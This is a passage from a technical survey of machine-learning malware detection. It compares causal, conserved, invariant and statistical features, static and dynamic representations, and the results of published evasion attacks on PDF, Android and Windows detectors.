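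Causation is a stronger claim than correlation because it concerns what happens when someone intervenes. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x. Calculating it from data collected without an experiment requires a causal graph, which is a diagram of how the variables influence one another, and an argument that the graph permits the calculation. Most papers on code analysis that use the word "causal" don't specify such a graph. In these papers, the word usually means that a feature seems related to behaviour, or that its link to the label held up in more than one dataset.

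The term "spurious" is also used loosely. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers now apply it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. If malware authors pack their programs because the programs are malicious, packing correlates with malice for a causal reason, even though packing itself does no harm. Labels also complicate causal explanations. Zheng and colleagues labelled an app malicious if more than four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, so a causal model of that label would have to explain how the antivirus products behave as well as how the app does.

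A feature can have one of these properties without the others. Tong and colleagues mention PDF files without a named author, which are often malicious because attackers don't bother to fill in the field. That pattern could last for years and count as invariant, but an attacker can end it in a moment by adding a name, and the missing name plays no part in the harm the file does.

### Conserved features in PDF detectors

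Tong and colleagues worked with three learned detectors for malicious PDF files, all of which use statistical features. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, images and scripts, and the route from the root of the tree to an object is called a structural path. SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths a file contains. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same meaning and has 961 features. PDFRate uses 135 measurements of content and metadata, such as file size and the number of times certain keywords occur. The researchers tested PDFRate with its original values and in a binary version that records only whether each value is zero.

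The main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It uses the detector's scores to guide these changes and checks in a sandbox that each altered file is still malicious. Tong and colleagues measured robustness as the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which the attack failed. Robustness was 16% for SL2013 and 2% each for Hidost and the original PDFRate.

To find conserved features, the researchers deleted the objects of a malicious PDF one at a time and ran each altered file in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detected malicious behaviour, the corresponding path was not conserved. If the behaviour stopped, they restored the file, replaced the same object with one from a benign PDF, and ran it again. A path was conserved for that file only if both changes stopped the behaviour. Only this search required running files, so the detectors remained static.

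The lists differed from one malicious file to another, so the researchers combined them. They dropped a path if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was necessary in. A path could therefore stay on the combined list even if it was dispensable in most of the files it appeared in. This left 8 conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, 7 out of 961 for Hidost and 4 out of 135 for the binary PDFRate. SL2013's eight include a path to a script that runs when the file opens. They also include the path to the document's pages, which is necessary to the attack but is weak evidence of whether a file is malicious.

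Ordinary statistical methods did not find the same features. Tong and colleagues trained a linear version of SL2013 with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and tightened the penalty until eight features remained, only three of which were conserved. To include all eight conserved features, they had to loosen the penalty until the model used 510. The eight-feature linear model was also easy to evade, so its weakness did not come from having too many features.

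A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of malware in the ordinary test set at a threshold where it flagged 4% of benign files. A rule that looked only for JavaScript, a scripting language that PDF files can contain, also resisted EvadeML. It missed 14% of malware at the same false positive rate, because 14% of the malicious files attacked without JavaScript. Both error rates are too high for practical use, since most scanned files are harmless and flagging 4% of them would produce a very large number of false alarms.

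### Retraining with the conserved features held fixed

Tong and colleagues got better results by keeping all the features and using the conserved ones to make training more realistic. They used a method called iterative retraining, in which they attacked the current detector, added the successful evasions to the training data with the label "malicious", and trained again. They repeated this until the attack found no new evasions or they reached a set number of rounds.

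The attack used for retraining can be EvadeML itself, which is slow, or a simulation that alters only feature vectors. The simulated attacker starts from a malicious vector x_M and searches for a vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ × ‖x − x_M‖²

Here f(x) is the detector's score, and the second term penalises large changes. The formula doesn't require the attack to keep working, so the simulation can evade the detector by deleting the script that does the damage. The researchers therefore added the constraint that xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i. They also tried holding fixed only the features that mention JavaScript, which they expected a human expert to choose.

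The table gives robustness against EvadeML for each kind of retraining.

| Detector | No retraining | EvadeML | Simulation, nothing fixed | Simulation, conserved features fixed | Simulation, JavaScript features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% | 100% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% | 53% |
| PDFRate, original values | 2% | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| PDFRate, binary values | 100% | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |

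For the two detectors based on structural paths, holding the conserved features fixed closed most or all of the gap between the simulation and the real attack and reduced the damage to ordinary accuracy. A likely reason is that the unconstrained simulation fills the training data with "malicious" examples that contain no working attack. A model trained on them has to treat harmless combinations of features as suspicious, and the unconstrained versions did raise more false alarms. The features an expert chose worked better than the tested list for SL2013 but much worse for Hidost, so a plausible guess about what the attack needs may not be good enough.

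The researchers had not expected the binary version of PDFRate to be robust. Reducing the counts to presence or absence raised robustness from 2% to 100% without any retraining, and accuracy on ordinary files stayed very high. As in the toy presence model, adding more copies of a keyword doesn't change the score, so an attacker can no longer adjust it in small steps. A coarser measurement of the same statistics may therefore provide much of the benefit that researchers hope to get from causal features, at least against this attack.

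### Attacks that move or rename the necessary part

Tong and colleagues also tested the retrained detectors against attacks not used in retraining. Detectors hardened against EvadeML often failed. MalGAN, which adds features typical of benign files, reduced their robustness to 0% in most cases, including that of the binary PDFRate, which had resisted EvadeML well. The versions retrained with conserved features fixed kept 100% robustness. The researchers applied MalGAN to feature vectors without building PDF files, but the attack only adds features, which is usually possible in a real file. Mimicry+, an attack that makes a malicious PDF resemble selected benign ones, overcame most of the protection PDFRate had gained from retraining against EvadeML, but failed against the versions retrained in simulation.

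Two other attacks defeated the conserved features. One, Reverse Mimicry, puts a malicious script into a benign PDF. Tong and colleagues used 376 such files that their sandbox confirmed were malicious. In some of them the script lay on a path that SL2013 and Hidost do not record, so the conserved features that should have revealed it were absent. The retrained detectors did better than those using conserved features alone, by almost 20 percentage points for Hidost, but they too missed some files. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on structural paths may be inherently difficult to harden.

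The last attack re-encoded the names of certain entries in the file. PDF readers interpret the re-encoded names the same way as the usual ones, but PDFRate's feature extractor recognised only the usual ones. Robustness fell to 0% for the detector that used only conserved features, while the binary PDFRate retrained with those features fixed kept 98%.

None of these changes removed the script the attack needed, but they did change the detector's measurement of it. A conserved feature is only as reliable as the program that extracts it, and a detector with few features has nothing else to rely on when extraction fails. The retrained detector still had the rest of its 135 features, and retraining had prepared it for malicious files in which many of them had changed. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for relying on necessary features than it first appears. In these experiments, necessary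 features were most useful as a constraint on training.

### Grouping features that occur together

Tests like those of Tong and colleagues come closest to showing which features an attack needs, but they require a sandbox run for every object in every file. They also work only if the sandbox detects the harm, and the researchers defined conserved features only for binary values. Other researchers have looked in the training data for substitutes that require less computation.

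Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, start from the idea that a working app must satisfy certain dependencies. An app that sends text messages, for example, needs both the permission and the call. No expert drew up the list of dependencies. The researchers calculated correlations between the 10,000 most common Drebin features in their training apps, and an algorithm sorted the features into groups around the ones most strongly correlated with others. Each group i then became a single new binary feature:

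lᵢ = 1 if σ(Σ wⱼxⱼ) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The sum covers the features in the group. The weight wⱼ reflects how closely feature j is connected to the group's central feature, σ is an S-shaped function that flattens large totals, and θ is a threshold. Adding one feature often leaves the group's value unchanged, so an attacker has to add several related features to switch it on.

Bostani and colleagues trained on 50,000 apps and compared their detector with the original Drebin and with Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly. They attacked 500 malicious apps with two methods that insert code from benign apps. EvadeDroid uses only the detector's output and made at most ten queries per app. PK-Greedy uses complete information about the detector, and the researchers adapted it to the new features. The last two columns show the share of attacked apps each detector still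 caught.

| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | False positives | EvadeDroid | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Drebin | 87.2% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 0.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 1.0% | 31.9% | 6.6% |
| Grouped features | 77.5% | 1.3% | 87.0% | 13.8% |

Grouping helped a great deal against the attacker with little information, but the grouped detector caught fewer than one app in seven under the adaptive attack. PK-Greedy had to add an average of 86 features instead of 9 to evade it, but a program does this automatically. The grouped detector caught 97.9% of the apps PK-Greedy had built to evade the original Drebin, which measures resistance only to an attacker who does not know which detector is in use. It also missed almost ten percentage points more malware than Drebin when nobody was attacking.

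The researchers also intervened on one feature, permission to use the internet, which is more common in benign apps than in malicious ones in their data. When they added it to malicious test apps that lacked it, the original Drebin's detection rate on those apps fell from 96.4% to 86.3%, while the grouped detector's did not change. This is good evidence that the grouped detector does not depend on that shortcut.

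The meaning of the groups is less clear. In the original Drebin, the feature that counts most strongly towards a benign verdict is an address in Google's app store, which Bostani and colleagues regard as a probable shortcut. The corresponding group in their own detector has seven features: three screens with names such as "SplashScreenActivity", three web addresses belonging to the Chinese companies Alibaba and Taobao, and one permission. They judge this group relevant to what apps do, but it could just as easily be the trace of one company's software components. Features may occur together because an app needs them all or because developers copy the same library, and correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

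### Invariance across time periods

Another approach treats the history of malware as a series of natural experiments. Shortcuts tend to come and go as tools and fashions change, so a feature that predicted malice in every past period may be more closely tied to the harm. Invariant risk minimisation turns this idea into a training method. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce it with pictures of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one set of pictures and 90% in another stand on green pasture, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between sets, so a model should ignore it and rely on the animal's shape.

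An ordinary model minimises its average error on all the training data combined. Invariant risk minimisation keeps the environments separate. It looks for a representation Φ and a final classifier w that solve

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every environment e

where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e and w̄ ranges over all possible classifiers. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best available in every environment at once. Suppose that 80% of packed files are malicious in January and 60% in February, while 95% of programs that transmit a stored credential are malicious in both months. The best weight for packing differs between the months, so no single classifier that uses packing this way can be optimal in both. The best weight for the transmission is the same, and a representation can keep it.

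The exact problem is very hard to solve, because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here w is a single number that multiplies the model's output. The gradient shows whether scaling the output up or down slightly would reduce the error in environment e. If the gradient is zero in every environment, the same scale suits all of them. λ sets the weight of this agreement relative to accuracy.

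Zheng and colleagues built on this penalty in TIF, a training method for Android detectors. TIF treats each month as an environment with its own scaling number. It adds contrastive learning, which pulls apps of the same class together around several centres in the model's internal representation, so that different malware families can have different centres. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to June 2025, using 357,344 apps in total. The table shows average monthly F1 scores for a neural network with Drebin's features.

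| Test year | Ordinary training | Contrastive learning only | Full TIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| 2017 | 0.752 | 0.782 | 0.815 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.720 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.665 |

TIF improved the score in every year, but detection still declined steeply. By 2017, the TIF model scored lower than the ordinary model had in 2015. The invariance penalty accounts for about a fifth of the gain in 2015, half in 2017 and 2019, and none in 2021. The rest comes from contrastive learning, which has no particular connection with causation. The gain was larger for malware families that had appeared in training (5.8%) than for new ones (3.2%), so some of what TIF learned was specific to known families.

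Zheng and colleagues also tested an earlier method that directly limits a linear detector's reliance on features whose behaviour changes over time. It lowered the 2015 score from 0.858 to 0.824 because those features still worked then. By 2021 they had stopped working, and the method raised the score from 0.645 to 0.716, almost level with TIF.

TIF relied on a mixture of features. For Airpush, a family of advertising malware, these included checks for a network connection and signals that the user had become active or installed an app. Zheng and colleagues reasonably connect these with software that waits for a good moment to show advertisements. But the two highest-ranked features in both training and test apps were a routine label from Android's layout files and an app-store address, and the ordinary model ranked the same two highest. Neither feature delivers an advertisement, and the address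 is of the kind that Bostani and colleagues identified as a probable shortcut. The two features may have stayed predictive for a decade only because nobody had a reason to change them.

### Why past invariance does not cover an attack

Zheng and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from their study, and the theory also gives good reason for caution. Arjovsky and colleagues want a model whose worst error is low across all possible environments, including ones in which someone has deliberately altered a variable, but training data contain only a few environments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that Arjovsky and colleagues' main guarantee covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

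Rosenfeld and colleagues studied examples with some invariant features and dₑ environmental features, whose link to the label varies between environments. They showed that a linear model trained by invariant risk minimisation recovers exactly the invariant features if the number of environments exceeds dₑ. Otherwise, the model also relies on environmental features, and a model that uses only environmental features can even have a lower training error than the correct one. TIF was trained on twelve months of data with thousands of Drebin features. Its network is not linear, so the theorem does not apply directly, but nothing in the theory suggests that twelve months would be enough.

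Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for nonlinear models. Such a model can look almost perfectly invariant on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained model once conditions differ enough. If the link between environmental features and labels reverses, the model's accuracy falls almost to zero. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not how often training produces them.

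An attacker tries to reverse the link between a feature and whether an app is malicious. Suppose that malicious apps lacked a certain harmless label in every month from 2014 to 2025. The label's absence would pass any test of invariance on those data, but an attacker could add the label the next day. The months differ because developers, tools and markets changed, and few of those changes were attempts to deceive this detector. Past data can usefully show that a feature was unstable, but a feature may have been stable only because nobody tried to change it.

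### A causal graph for vulnerable code

Few papers in the area state an explicit causal graph, and one that does deals with a different task. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, study models that look for accidental flaws in ordinary source code. In their graph, unobserved influences such as a programmer's experience affect both the code and the chance of a flaw. Those influences show up in the choice of variable names and API calls, M, which the model may then use as shortcuts. If the graph is right, averaging over M removes the misleading path:

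P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, M) × P(M)

Their method, CausalVul, combines the code under examination with names and calls from 40 randomly chosen training examples and averages the predictions. The researchers assumed the graph rather than deriving it from data. The adjustment also works only if names and calls capture every way the hidden influences affect the code.

The CausalVul tests closely resemble padding, because they inserted API calls that never run, chosen because they were common in training examples with the opposite label. On one dataset, this lowered the F1 score of a model called UniXcoder from 0.63 to 0.34, while inserting random unused code lowered it only to 0.62. With CausalVul's best setting, the score on a similarly altered test set was 0.57, compared with 0.35 without it. On a second dataset, where flawed code was rare, the score rose only from 0.09 to 0.14. The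 adjustment can clearly reduce dependence on a shortcut that researchers have identified and built into the graph, but it offers no protection against shortcuts they have not thought of, which an attacker can look for.

### How many features an attacker cannot change

Gimenez and colleagues reject the idea of building a static detector only from features that are hard to modify. They call it "moot for malware analysis" because an attacker can alter almost every static feature at least partly by adding sections or calls. The difficulty depends on whether the attacker is adding or removing something. Common tools can add a section to a finished program automatically, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who has bought or rented malware may not have. The researchers hand-picked features that are difficult to change, or difficult to reduce, and ended up with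 40, compared with thousands in EMBER.

The small number and the loss of accuracy from using so little information are both consistent with Tong and colleagues' lists of four to eight features. But the objection is strongest against features that must be neither added nor removed. Adding content to a file cannot remove a script, so a detector that treats the script's presence as suspicious can still use that evidence however large the file becomes. Monotone detectors, in which additions can never make a file look less malicious, rely on this and need features that are hard to remove, even if they are easy to add.

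Detectors can also use features tied to execution, which describe the harm more directly than a structural path or a header value does. In the toy script, replacing `read_secret` with `read_secret_ex` removes a suspicious token, but the stolen credential still flows to `send`. The attacker cannot remove that flow and still send the credential, but may be able to surround it with harmless activity if execution traces can be padded too. The detector must also extract the flow correctly. A tool that recognises only `read_secret` as a source of credentials will miss the flow after the replacement, just as PDFRate's extractor missed the script names that every PDF reader could interpret.

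## The view that simple statistics are the better default

To describe what a program does, a detector must run it or reconstruct its logic from the file, and both can fail or take a long time. Statistical features can be extracted from almost any file in a fraction of a second, and on ordinary test files they are at least as accurate as more elaborate descriptions. On this view, a detector should use statistics by default and a more elaborate representation only when its benefits justify the extra time and risk of failure.

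Analysis time matters because there are so many files. If each of VirusTotal's 1.8 million daily samples spent four minutes in a sandbox, 5,000 virtual machines would have to run around the clock. If each took 0.027 seconds, a typical time for a table of static features, a single computer could process them all in under 14 hours. A fast detector that checks every file may therefore stop more malware than a better but slower one that can check only a few.

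### The same files in four forms

Studies of new representations often use their own collections of files, so it is hard to tell whether a better score comes from the representation or from the files. *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations* (Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by describing the same Windows programs in four ways. In a table, each program is a fixed-length row of numbers. In a graph, nodes stand for items such as functions or calls, and edges for the links between them.

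| Representation | What it records | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Static table | 2,381 EMBER values, including byte counts, strings, header fields and imports | Boosted decision trees |
| Static graph | Which functions call which, and the paths that execution could take within each function | Graph neural network |
| Dynamic table | Names and counts of the files, processes, services and settings that the program used during a run | Boosted decision trees |
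| Dynamic graph | The calls the program made during a run, with four kinds of link between them | Graph neural network |

Boosted decision trees are a series of small trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. A graph neural network repeatedly updates the values at each node using its neighbours' values, then combines the values from all the nodes into one description of the program.

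The malware came from BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020. Bettaieb and colleagues took 500 files from each of 20 common families. The benign files came from a Windows 10 machine on which they had installed packages from Chocolatey, a software repository. They kept only files for which all four extractions worked. After balancing, this left 6,792 malicious and 6,792 benign files, and they used 70% for training. The test malware was newer than the training malware.

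A separate out-of-distribution test used 804 malicious files collected in November 2024 from MalwareBazaar, a public malware repository, and 804 benign files from a collection of portable freeware.

### Coverage and speed

The table shows how often each extraction succeeded and how long it took. A quarter of the files took longer than the times in the last row.

| | Static table | Static graph | Dynamic table | Dynamic graph |
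|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS malware | 100% | 91.3% | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| Chocolatey benign files | 99.8% | 99.2% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| MalwareBazaar malware | 100% | 98.1% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Portable freeware | 100% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Median time | 0.027 s | 0.224 s | 0.031 s | 0.141 s |
| Third-quartile time | 0.128 s | 1.070 s | 0.082 s | 1.900 s |

The times for dynamic features cover only converting a finished sandbox report. Producing the report takes another 3 to 5 minutes per file, so a dynamic table takes roughly 7,000 to 11,000 times as long as a static one. An emulator, which imitates the operating system in software, narrows the gap. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues measured about 8.1 seconds per file for emulation and 0.26 seconds for EMBER features, so emulation took about 30 times as long.

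Extraction failures were concentrated in certain families. The sandbox produced nothing usable for two families of 500 files each, called small and sillyp2p. The disassembler, which recovers a program's instructions from its bytes, produced a usable graph for only 94 of the 500 files in a third family, sfone. The static table covered every file in all three families.

The main comparison leaves out every file on which any extraction failed, so it doesn't count the ability of static features to handle files that fail in the sandbox. Bettaieb and colleagues also tested the static models on files that had failed only in the sandbox. The static table model caught 85.9% of the malware, down from 99.4%, and the static graph model caught 83.2%, down from 99.3%. Detection probably fell because the models had no training examples from the two missing families. In practice, a static detector could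 have trained on those families, but a dynamic detector could neither train on them nor classify them.

### Accuracy on familiar files

On in-distribution files, all four representations did very well.

| | Static table | Static graph | Dynamic table | Dynamic graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.645 |
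| Out-of-distribution malware caught | 53.7% | 53.9% | 41.4% | 31.1% |

The in-distribution test had 4,076 files, so these accuracies correspond to about 12, 53, 20 and 45 errors. The static table made about eight fewer errors than the dynamic table. Bettaieb and colleagues did no significance tests, and a lead that small could easily change with another sample or training run. The result supports the claim that simple statistics are as good on in-distribution files, but not that they are better.

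Scores this high may also mean that the files are too easy to separate. In the talk *Static, Dynamic, Symbolic*, Bertrand Van Ouytsel (2025), who co-authored the study, reported that a few EMBER features have a disproportionate influence in several academic collections, including BODMAS. Van Ouytsel recommended static features as a first stage that takes little compute, but warned that researchers need to check them for shortcuts.

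An earlier and larger study also found that static features worked slightly better than dynamic ones. Dambra, Han and colleagues (*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, 2023) collected 100 malicious files from each of 670 families, along with 16,611 benign files. They extracted static and dynamic features from every file and trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The F1 score was 0.957 with static features, 0.926 with dynamic features and 0.948 with both.

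The errors behind these averages were distributed very differently across families. The dynamic model detected every test file in 465 of the 670 families, compared with 242 for the static model, but it did badly on some of the others. Missing data does not seem to explain this pattern. Many programs had used no files, services or processes that the features could describe, but Dambra and colleagues found no significant correlation between a family's rate of missing values and how well the model detected it.

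Two more recent studies support this view. Ponte and colleagues built a detector that checks signatures, then applies a model to EMBER features, and finally applies a neural network to emulation reports. Its detection rate fell as they passed more files to the neural network, which they regard as one of the best available for behavioural reports.

*Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) compared simple models with DetectBERT, a neural network that reads an app's code. The comparison used the dataset originally used for DetectBERT, which has 158,803 apps, and gave the simple models 2,919 static features, such as permissions, component names and network addresses. The best simple model had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for DetectBERT, and needed much less computing time. The test did not separate older apps from newer ones, and results on the paper's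 other datasets were mixed.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar files

In the out-of-distribution test by Bettaieb and colleagues, every representation missed close to half of the malware or more. False alarms stayed rare, so the main problem was unfamiliar malware being labelled as benign. The static table and static graph performed about equally well, differing by about three files out of 1,608, but the static table classified about 95 more files correctly than the dynamic table. Chance typically moves accuracy by about one percentage point in a test set of this size, so the selection of test files probably doesn't explain this lead. It could still depend on the training files or the sandbox.

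Dambra and colleagues found the reverse on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 families absent from training. A model using static features caught 81.5% of them, one using dynamic features caught 89.8%, and one using both caught 90.8%. They suggest that static features identify known samples precisely, while new families often repeat old behaviour. But on another 16,500 malicious files that antivirus products had given only generic names, the static model caught 94.3% and the dynamic model only 80.5%. Neither set contained benign files, so we cannot tell from these figures whether false alarms also rose.

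The composition of the training set matters too. When Dambra and colleagues trained on 70 families, the dynamic model caught 24.2% of the generic malware, compared with 80.5% after training on all 670. Bettaieb and colleagues had only 18 families left after the sandbox failures, which may have hurt their dynamic models. The small number of families can't be the whole explanation, because the dynamic model was ahead in Dambra and colleagues' tests on new families even with 70 training families.

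The sandboxes also differed. Dambra and colleagues ran each file for up to five minutes on Windows 10, with full internet access and a tool that counters common sandbox-detection methods. Bettaieb and colleagues ran each file for two minutes on Windows 7 with no simulated network, where malware from 2024 may have shown less behaviour that a model could recognise. The two studies used nearly the same dynamic features, so their disagreement shows how much conclusions about these features depend on how researchers collect them.

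### Packed files

Bettaieb and colleagues then tried to pack their in-distribution test files with UPX, a common packer. It could pack only 32% of the malicious files and 22% of the benign ones. They did not retrain the models.

| | Static table | Static graph | Dynamic table | Dynamic graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.947 | 0.528 | 0.927 | 0.732 |
| Malware caught | 96.3% | 100% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
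| Benign files flagged | 6.9% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 40.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malware caught and the share of benign files passed, so the last row can be calculated from the other two.

The model using the static graph caught all the malware because it flagged almost every packed file. After packing, the graph mainly describes the short routine that unpacks the program, and the model treated this routine as a sign of malice. So a feature that describes possible execution can still become a shortcut, because the unpacking routine runs but does no harm.

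The model trained on the static table had the highest balanced accuracy, even though packing changed all but three of the features it used. Bettaieb and colleagues conclude that packing altered the values without hiding the difference between malicious and benign files. But this model also flagged about ten times as many benign files as the model trained on the dynamic table. Since most scanned files are benign, that could matter more in practice than catching another 10% of the malware. A fair ranking would compare the models at the same false positive rate, which this test did not do.

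Packing does not change a program's behaviour, so the dynamic models should have had an advantage. The researchers suspect that unpacking used up part of the two-minute run. They tested only UPX, and a packer that hides more of the file could hurt the static table more.

Dambra and colleagues studied packing done by the malware's own writers. They found a known packer or similar protection on 22% of their samples, and the share of packed files in a family had almost no correlation (0.015) with how well static features detected that family. For packed files, byte sequences became more important and features based on the program's instructions less important. Packers often leave parts of a file unchanged, or transform them in a regular way, and byte sequences from those parts can work like signatures. This makes static features useful against common packers, although the model may be recognising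 particular files rather than anything harmful in them.

### An attack on the static table

The static-table model did worst when someone tried to evade it. Bettaieb and colleagues used MAB-Malware, a tool that changes a file's static properties while trying to preserve its behaviour, and learns from the detector's responses which kinds of change work. They ran it against their static-table model, using malware that the model had detected, and then gave the modified files to the static-graph model as well.

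Afterwards, they added modified versions of the training malware to the training set and retrained both models from scratch. The table shows the results before and after retraining.

| | Table, in distribution | Graph, in distribution | Table, out of distribution | Graph, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before retraining | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.984 | 0.014 |
| Accuracy on ordinary files before retraining | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
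| Accuracy on ordinary files after retraining | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.532 | 0.795 |
| Accuracy on evading malware after retraining | 0.999 | – | 0.106 | 0.833 |

Almost every modified file evaded the static table. The retrained model caught 99.9% of the in-distribution malware that had evaded the old one, but only 10.6% of such malware from other sources. Its accuracy on unmodified files from those sources fell from 0.764 to 0.532, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, since half of the files were malicious. Bettaieb and colleagues attribute this to a known side effect of hardening, in which a model trained to withstand one kind of change can become worse at handling others. The retrained model may also have learned to recognise traces of MAB-Malware's changes in familiar families, which would explain the gap between the two sets.

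This is strong evidence that high accuracy on ordinary files does not protect a static table from an attacker, but much weaker evidence that static graphs are robust. MAB-Malware optimised its changes against the table, and most of them affected parts of the file that the graph does not describe. The zero therefore resembles Delphi Scanner's unchanged score after edits to a header it never reads. Six files evaded the graph model in the out-of-distribution test, all after the tool had added a section containing benign functions, which changed the graph. An attack designed for graphs might have made far more changes like this, and other researchers have since built such attacks.

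Bettaieb and colleagues ran no attack on the dynamic representations. MAB-Malware would have been a poor test of them because it aims to leave behaviour unchanged. The lack of significance tests matters little for a gap as wide as 0.991 against 0.000, but it matters more for the graph model's rise from 0.762 to 0.795 after retraining. That rise rests on a single new training run with about twice as much malware as benign software, so the retrained model may have scored higher because it flagged more files.

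Unchanged behaviour also doesn't guarantee that a dynamic detector will catch the malware. Ponte and colleagues attacked their combined detector by appending padding to files or placing it in new sections. The neural network that reads behavioural reports rarely stopped files that had evaded the static model, and the version trained on the fewest reports stopped almost none. Stable behaviour doesn't help a detector that already misclassified the program before it was padded.

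### Static or dynamic, statistical or execution-tied

These studies mostly compare static with dynamic features, but the dispute over robustness is about statistical features versus those tied to execution. Static and dynamic analysis can each produce both kinds.

| | Statistical | Execution-tied |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Byte histogram, header values, presence of strings | Possible calls between functions, possible paths through the code |
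| Dynamic analysis | Names of files and processes in a report, number of settings changed | A value that passes from one recorded call to another |

Dambra and colleagues' dynamic table is mostly statistical. About 99% of its 90,001 features record the name of a particular file or process. Each name comes from an event during a run, but the table does not record where the data went or what purpose the action served. One of its most important features was a temporary file name that probably just indicates a self-extracting installer.

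Shortcuts are common in such tables. *Trident* cites a sandbox collection in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of samples, all of them malware. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, found that models trained on sandbox traces learned to treat very short traces as malicious, because malware that detects a sandbox often stops early. This pattern was absent on users' own computers.

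For the toy script, a dynamic table might record only that the program opened the credential store and made one connection, but the harmless version that sends a greeting does both too. A dynamic graph could distinguish the two by the edge from `read_secret` to `send`. A static graph could show that the script contains both calls and a path from one to the other, but the path might never run.

Real dynamic graphs are less precise than this. Bettaieb and colleagues linked two calls if one followed the other, if their arguments shared at least five characters, if one call's return value shared at least five characters with the other's arguments, or if one call's name appeared in the other's arguments. Only the return-value rule approximates a data dependence. Two unrelated calls that use the same folder can share five characters, while a password that the program encrypts before sending may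 leave no match. The researchers also merged all calls to the same function within a process, so an edge to `send` does not show which message contained the value.

The choice of model further complicates the comparison. Bettaieb and colleagues trained decision trees, which work well with a few thousand examples, on the tables, and neural networks on the graphs, using 9,508 files. Dambra and colleagues had decided against neural networks because good results seemed to require far more data, citing at least 400,000 samples. Bettaieb and colleagues also labelled each function in the dynamic graph with an arbitrary number, and they note that other researchers use richer descriptions. Their results are a fair guide to how the four complete systems perform, but they don't reliably indicate how much useful information each representation contains.

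*What Malware Actually Does* (2026) has a more extreme form of the same problem. A combination of simple models that used counts from behaviour graphs, such as the number of calls and registry reads, had an accuracy of 0.944. A graph neural network had 0.763, but every node in its input carried the same placeholder value, so it could not distinguish kinds of object. The paper rightly calls the comparison preliminary. The network's reported errors and scores also imply a test set of about 720 graphs, which doesn't fit the stated 1,554.

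A better test of the distinction would hold the sandbox reports fixed and vary how the detector uses them. *Trident* comes close, using reports for 90,893 BODMAS files, with the first month for training and the following twelve for testing. Some models used a table of strings from the reports. For another detector, a language model examined 4,307 malware reports and wrote 13,998 rules, each describing a suspicious behaviour. Discarding every rule that matched any of 7,006 benign files left 8,648. When only a few groups of rules matched a file, the language model also assessed it.

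| Detector | Average F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, static EMBER table | 0.966 | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, table of behaviour strings | 0.945 | 2.51% |
| Behaviour rules with language model | 0.966 | 0.24% |

The static table led the rules by one or two points for the first eight months. Its F1 score then fell to about 0.91, while the rules' score stayed fairly steady. On families absent from training, the static table missed more malware than the rules in 11 of the 12 months. The table of behaviour strings also deteriorated, even though it came from the same reports as the rules, so running the programs was not enough to keep a detector accurate over time.

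Part of the rules' advantage may come from the language model's general knowledge, such as the fact that Spotify is a music service. The model might also have encountered these older files in its training data. To check this, the researchers wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. These rules caught 93.9% of 589 other malware files from that year, but the researchers had no new benign files to measure false alarms. The malware that the original rules missed usually had very short reports, because the program had crashed or hidden its behaviour. The static table could still classify those files. A majority vote among the static table, the rules and the language model reached an F1 score of 0.982 with a false positive rate of 0.03%, better than any of the three alone.

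## The view that robustness comes from how the detector is trained and shaped

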